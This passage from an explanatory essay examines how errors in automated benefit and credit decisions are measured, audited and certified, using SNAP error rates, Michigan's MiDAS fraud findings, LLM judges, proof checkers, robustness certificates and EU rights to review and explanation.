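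SNAP's payment error rate also leaves out eligible applicants whom a state wrongly rejected, although it counts payments to ineligible ones (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026, *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*). A state could therefore lower its rate by refusing everyone whose case was doubtful.

Those refusals would show up in the other rate, but that rate combines wrong decisions with paperwork faults. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the 2023 rate of 44.5%. The decision was inaccurate in 17% of cases, and reviewers lacked the information to judge another 2%. The rest came from problems such as late or unclear notices. In the 2024 fiscal year, the combined rate ranged from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*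 (2025).

Sampling error is large for individual states. In 2023, USDA's own reviews covered between 155 and 428 cases per state, and Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that a typical state's 95% interval was about 4.4 percentage points wide. From October 2027, states will have to pay up to 15% of benefit costs, with the share rising at payment error rate thresholds two percentage points apart. A state measured at 8.5% would owe twice as much as one measured at 7.1%, though the data can't reliably distinguish them. An older penalty system, still in force, allows for this uncertainty by using the lower end of the interval.

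The reviewers can also be at fault. USDA published no national SNAP payment error rates for 2015 and 2016 after it examined the integrity of the review systems, according to the Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Quality Control Annual Reports*.

Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that the reviews cost about $100 million a year. In 2023 the reviews covered 45,467 cases from a caseload of 22.2 million households, so each one cost roughly $2,200. Checking every household this thoroughly would cost about $49 billion, more than half of the $90 billion SNAP paid out that year.

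### What outcomes and appeals leave out

Organisations often rely on errors that come to light without an audit, and these are a biased sample. An audit can't solve the selective labels problem for a bank, because a loan the bank refused has no outcome to check.

One remedy is to accept a few of the rejected applicants at random. If a bank would normally refuse 10,000 people, it could lend to 100 of them. If 60 repay, the bank can estimate that about 6,000 of the refusals were mistaken, though it loses money on the other 40 loans. But a court could hardly release defendants at random to test predictions of who will commit a violent crime.

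The agency has an easier task, because its auditors can check whether a refused claimant was eligible. But if it relies on appeals instead, it sees only the people who appeal. Suppose 20% of the 1,000 wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 2% of the 25,000 correctly refused. The agency then receives 700 appeals, of which 200 succeed. The 29% success rate is far higher than the share of all refusals that were wrong, which is 3.8%, and the agency has found only a fifth of its errors.

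### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made many errors that appeals mostly failed to correct. It launched MiDAS in October 2013. According to a federal court opinion in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020, Justia), the software searched claimants' records for discrepancies, decided whether they had committed fraud and collected the money, partly by taking tax refunds and wages. When it flagged a claimant, it sent a questionnaire and then made a decision automatically. According to a later appeals court opinion on FindLaw, the system found fraud when claimants didn't return the questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers.

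The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions around August 2015. Staff had warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* recounts. The agency then reviewed all the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

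| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

An often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases from the same period, or 7% of the total. The later review reversed about nine times as many findings as those appeals would have if every one had succeeded.

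The result also depends on what counts as an error. In most of the reversed cases, the agency was right that the claimant had received money she wasn't entitled to, but wrong that she had intended to commit fraud. Someone who audited only the payments could have concluded that the system worked well.

A very small random audit would have exposed the problem. If 85% of the computer's findings were wrong, auditors who checked 20 at random would have had less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding fewer than 10 errors. But those 20 checks couldn't have shown which of the other 40,175 findings were wrong. To correct those, the agency had to review the cases individually, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

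### When the reviewer is wrong

Reviewers who can see the system's answer may simply accept it. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, describes over-reliance on an AI's risk score as a predictable feature of how people decide under pressure. If the agency's auditors accept half of the wrong decisions they see, an audit will find a 1% error rate when the true rate is 2%.

In Michigan, investigators were involved in 22,589 of the fraud findings, and the review still reversed 44% of them. The share was much higher for findings made by the computer alone, but the difference doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the cases that reached them may have been different to begin with. The figures also can't show whether investigators deferred to the computer or made mistakes of their own.

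An agency can reduce the problem by hiding the system's answer until the auditor has recorded their own. It can also measure how often auditors err by mixing in cases that another team has already settled.

False positives, where auditors mark right decisions as wrong, matter more when errors are rare. Suppose auditors recognise 90% of wrong decisions but also mark 1% of right ones as wrong. If the true error rate is 2%, they report a rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.01 × 98%, or about 2.8%, and more than a third of the decisions they mark as wrong are right.

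A language model used as a judge can check every decision cheaply, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose it classifies 95% of right decisions and 95% of wrong decisions correctly. It will mark 6.8% of the agency's decisions as wrong, and 72% of those will be right. If the agency reversed every decision marked as wrong, it would introduce more errors than it corrected.

If the agency knows how often the judge errs, it can correct the average:

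true error rate = (share marked wrong − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (6.8 − 5) / (95 − 5), or 2%. But if the judge's false alarm rate rises from 5% to 6% and the agency doesn't notice, the corrected estimate rises to 3.1% even though the system is no worse. People therefore have to keep checking some of the judge's work, especially when the judge and the system are built on the same model and may make the same mistakes.

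### Proofs and recomputed entitlements

Some answers can be certified one at a time. A *proof checker* is a program that reads a mathematical proof in a formal language and checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If it accepts the proof, the theorem is true as written, provided the checker has no bugs. Even if 99% of an AI system's proofs are faulty, that is no reason to doubt one the checker has accepted.

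The checker checks a proof of the formal statement as written, which may not be the statement somebody meant to prove. If the statement's definition of a prime number mistakenly includes 1, the checker can correctly accept a proof about the wrong set of numbers.

A *rules engine* does something similar for entitlements. It applies a law, written as code, to the facts of a case. Suppose housing support is 600 a month minus half of any income above 1,000, with nothing for incomes above 1,700. The woman with irregular shifts declared 1,300, so her award is 600 − 150, or 450. Anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that the award follows from the rules and the recorded income.

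Checking the decisions does not establish that the recorded income is correct. If her second job pays 500 a month, her income is 1,800 and she is entitled to nothing, so the engine would have certified the wrong award.

The rules in the code can also be wrong. In some of Michigan's reversed cases, employers had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that claimants hadn't earned them in the weeks for which they claimed benefits. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then loses her job. Dividing that evenly over 13 weeks gives $500 a week, so she appears to have worked while claiming benefits. Repeating the calculation would give the same false result.

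Refusals can be easier to certify than approvals. If verified payslips show an income of 1,800 and the law makes no exceptions, the woman is over the limit whatever else she earns. To certify an approval, the agency would have to establish that she has no other income, which payslips cannot prove.

Some legal questions can't be reduced to a calculation. A computer can work out how much a claimant in Michigan was overpaid, but not whether she intended to commit fraud. Recalculating also can't check a bank's prediction that a borrower will default next year, or an employer's prediction that an applicant will do well in a job, because the records available on the day of the decision don't contain the right answer.

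### Robustness certificates

A *robustness certificate* proves, for a single case, that the model would give the same answer for every record within some distance of the actual one. This shows that the answer is stable, but it could still be wrong.

Suppose the agency's model lowers its score by 0.02 for every extra 100 of monthly income. The woman with irregular shifts scored 0.91, and the cut-off is 0.80. Her income would have to be 550 higher for her score to fall to the cut-off, so the agency can correctly certify that no smaller mistake in her income would change the decision. But the approval is still wrong, because her income is over the legal limit when her second job is included. Including that job would lower her score only to 0.81, so the model would still approve her.

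Complex models need other methods. In *randomised smoothing*, an analyst adds random noise to a record many times and takes the most common answer as the decision. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every feature, and a share p of the noisy copies give that answer, the answer can't change within a distance of

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 0.5, the certified distance is 0.64 when p is 90% and 1.16 when p is 99%. In practice, the analyst estimates p from a finite number of copies, so the certificate comes with a confidence level such as 99.9%.

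None of this requires knowing the right answer. A model that approved everybody would earn a certificate of unlimited distance for each claim.

These certificates are useful against small measurement errors and people who slightly alter a record to change the result. They can also show which decisions a minor typing error could reverse.

### Rights to a review and an explanation

People in the European Union have legal rights over individual decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.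 A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system listed in the Act, including systems that assess eligibility for public benefits. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

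Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed later dates for the main rules on high-risk systems and new wording for Article 22 of the GDPR, so the current rules depend on which amendments have since become law.

Neither article, as originally adopted, limits the probability that a decision is wrong. An explanation can be accurate and complete even when the decision is mistaken, and an official who steps in may defer to the system. People also tend to use these rights only against decisions that hurt them. The woman with irregular shifts had no reason to contest her approval in March, and may first learn of the mistake when the agency asks for the money back.

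A right to object is also of little use to someone who doesn't know what she is accused of. In Michigan, the district court found that the system's forms did not adequately inform claimants that they were being accused of fraud. Some claimants sued the state in 2015, but its Supreme Court did not rule until July 2022 that they could seek damages, according to State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). In the separate federal case, the appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the claimants hadn't shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

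### Reconstructing a decision from records

To explain or contest a decision months later, someone has to find out how the system reached it. Piernot describes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* why this can be impossible. A decision often comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people, and different organisations control different parts. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds. The supplier may also have updated or replaced the model since the decision.

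To reproduce the March approval, the agency would need the claimant's record as it stood that day, including the address history it added from its own files. It would also need the exact model, the cut-off of 0.80 and any later rule that could have changed the result. If her score had been very close to the cut-off, the agency might also need to know what type of processor did the calculation. With these, it could rerun the model and get 0.91.

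An AI agent's decision is harder to reconstruct, because rerunning the agent may produce a different decision. If the agent approved a case in March without asking about other jobs, but asks about them when an auditor repeats the case in September, the second run doesn't show why the agent approved the case. Only a log from March can show which questions the agent asked and which records it read.
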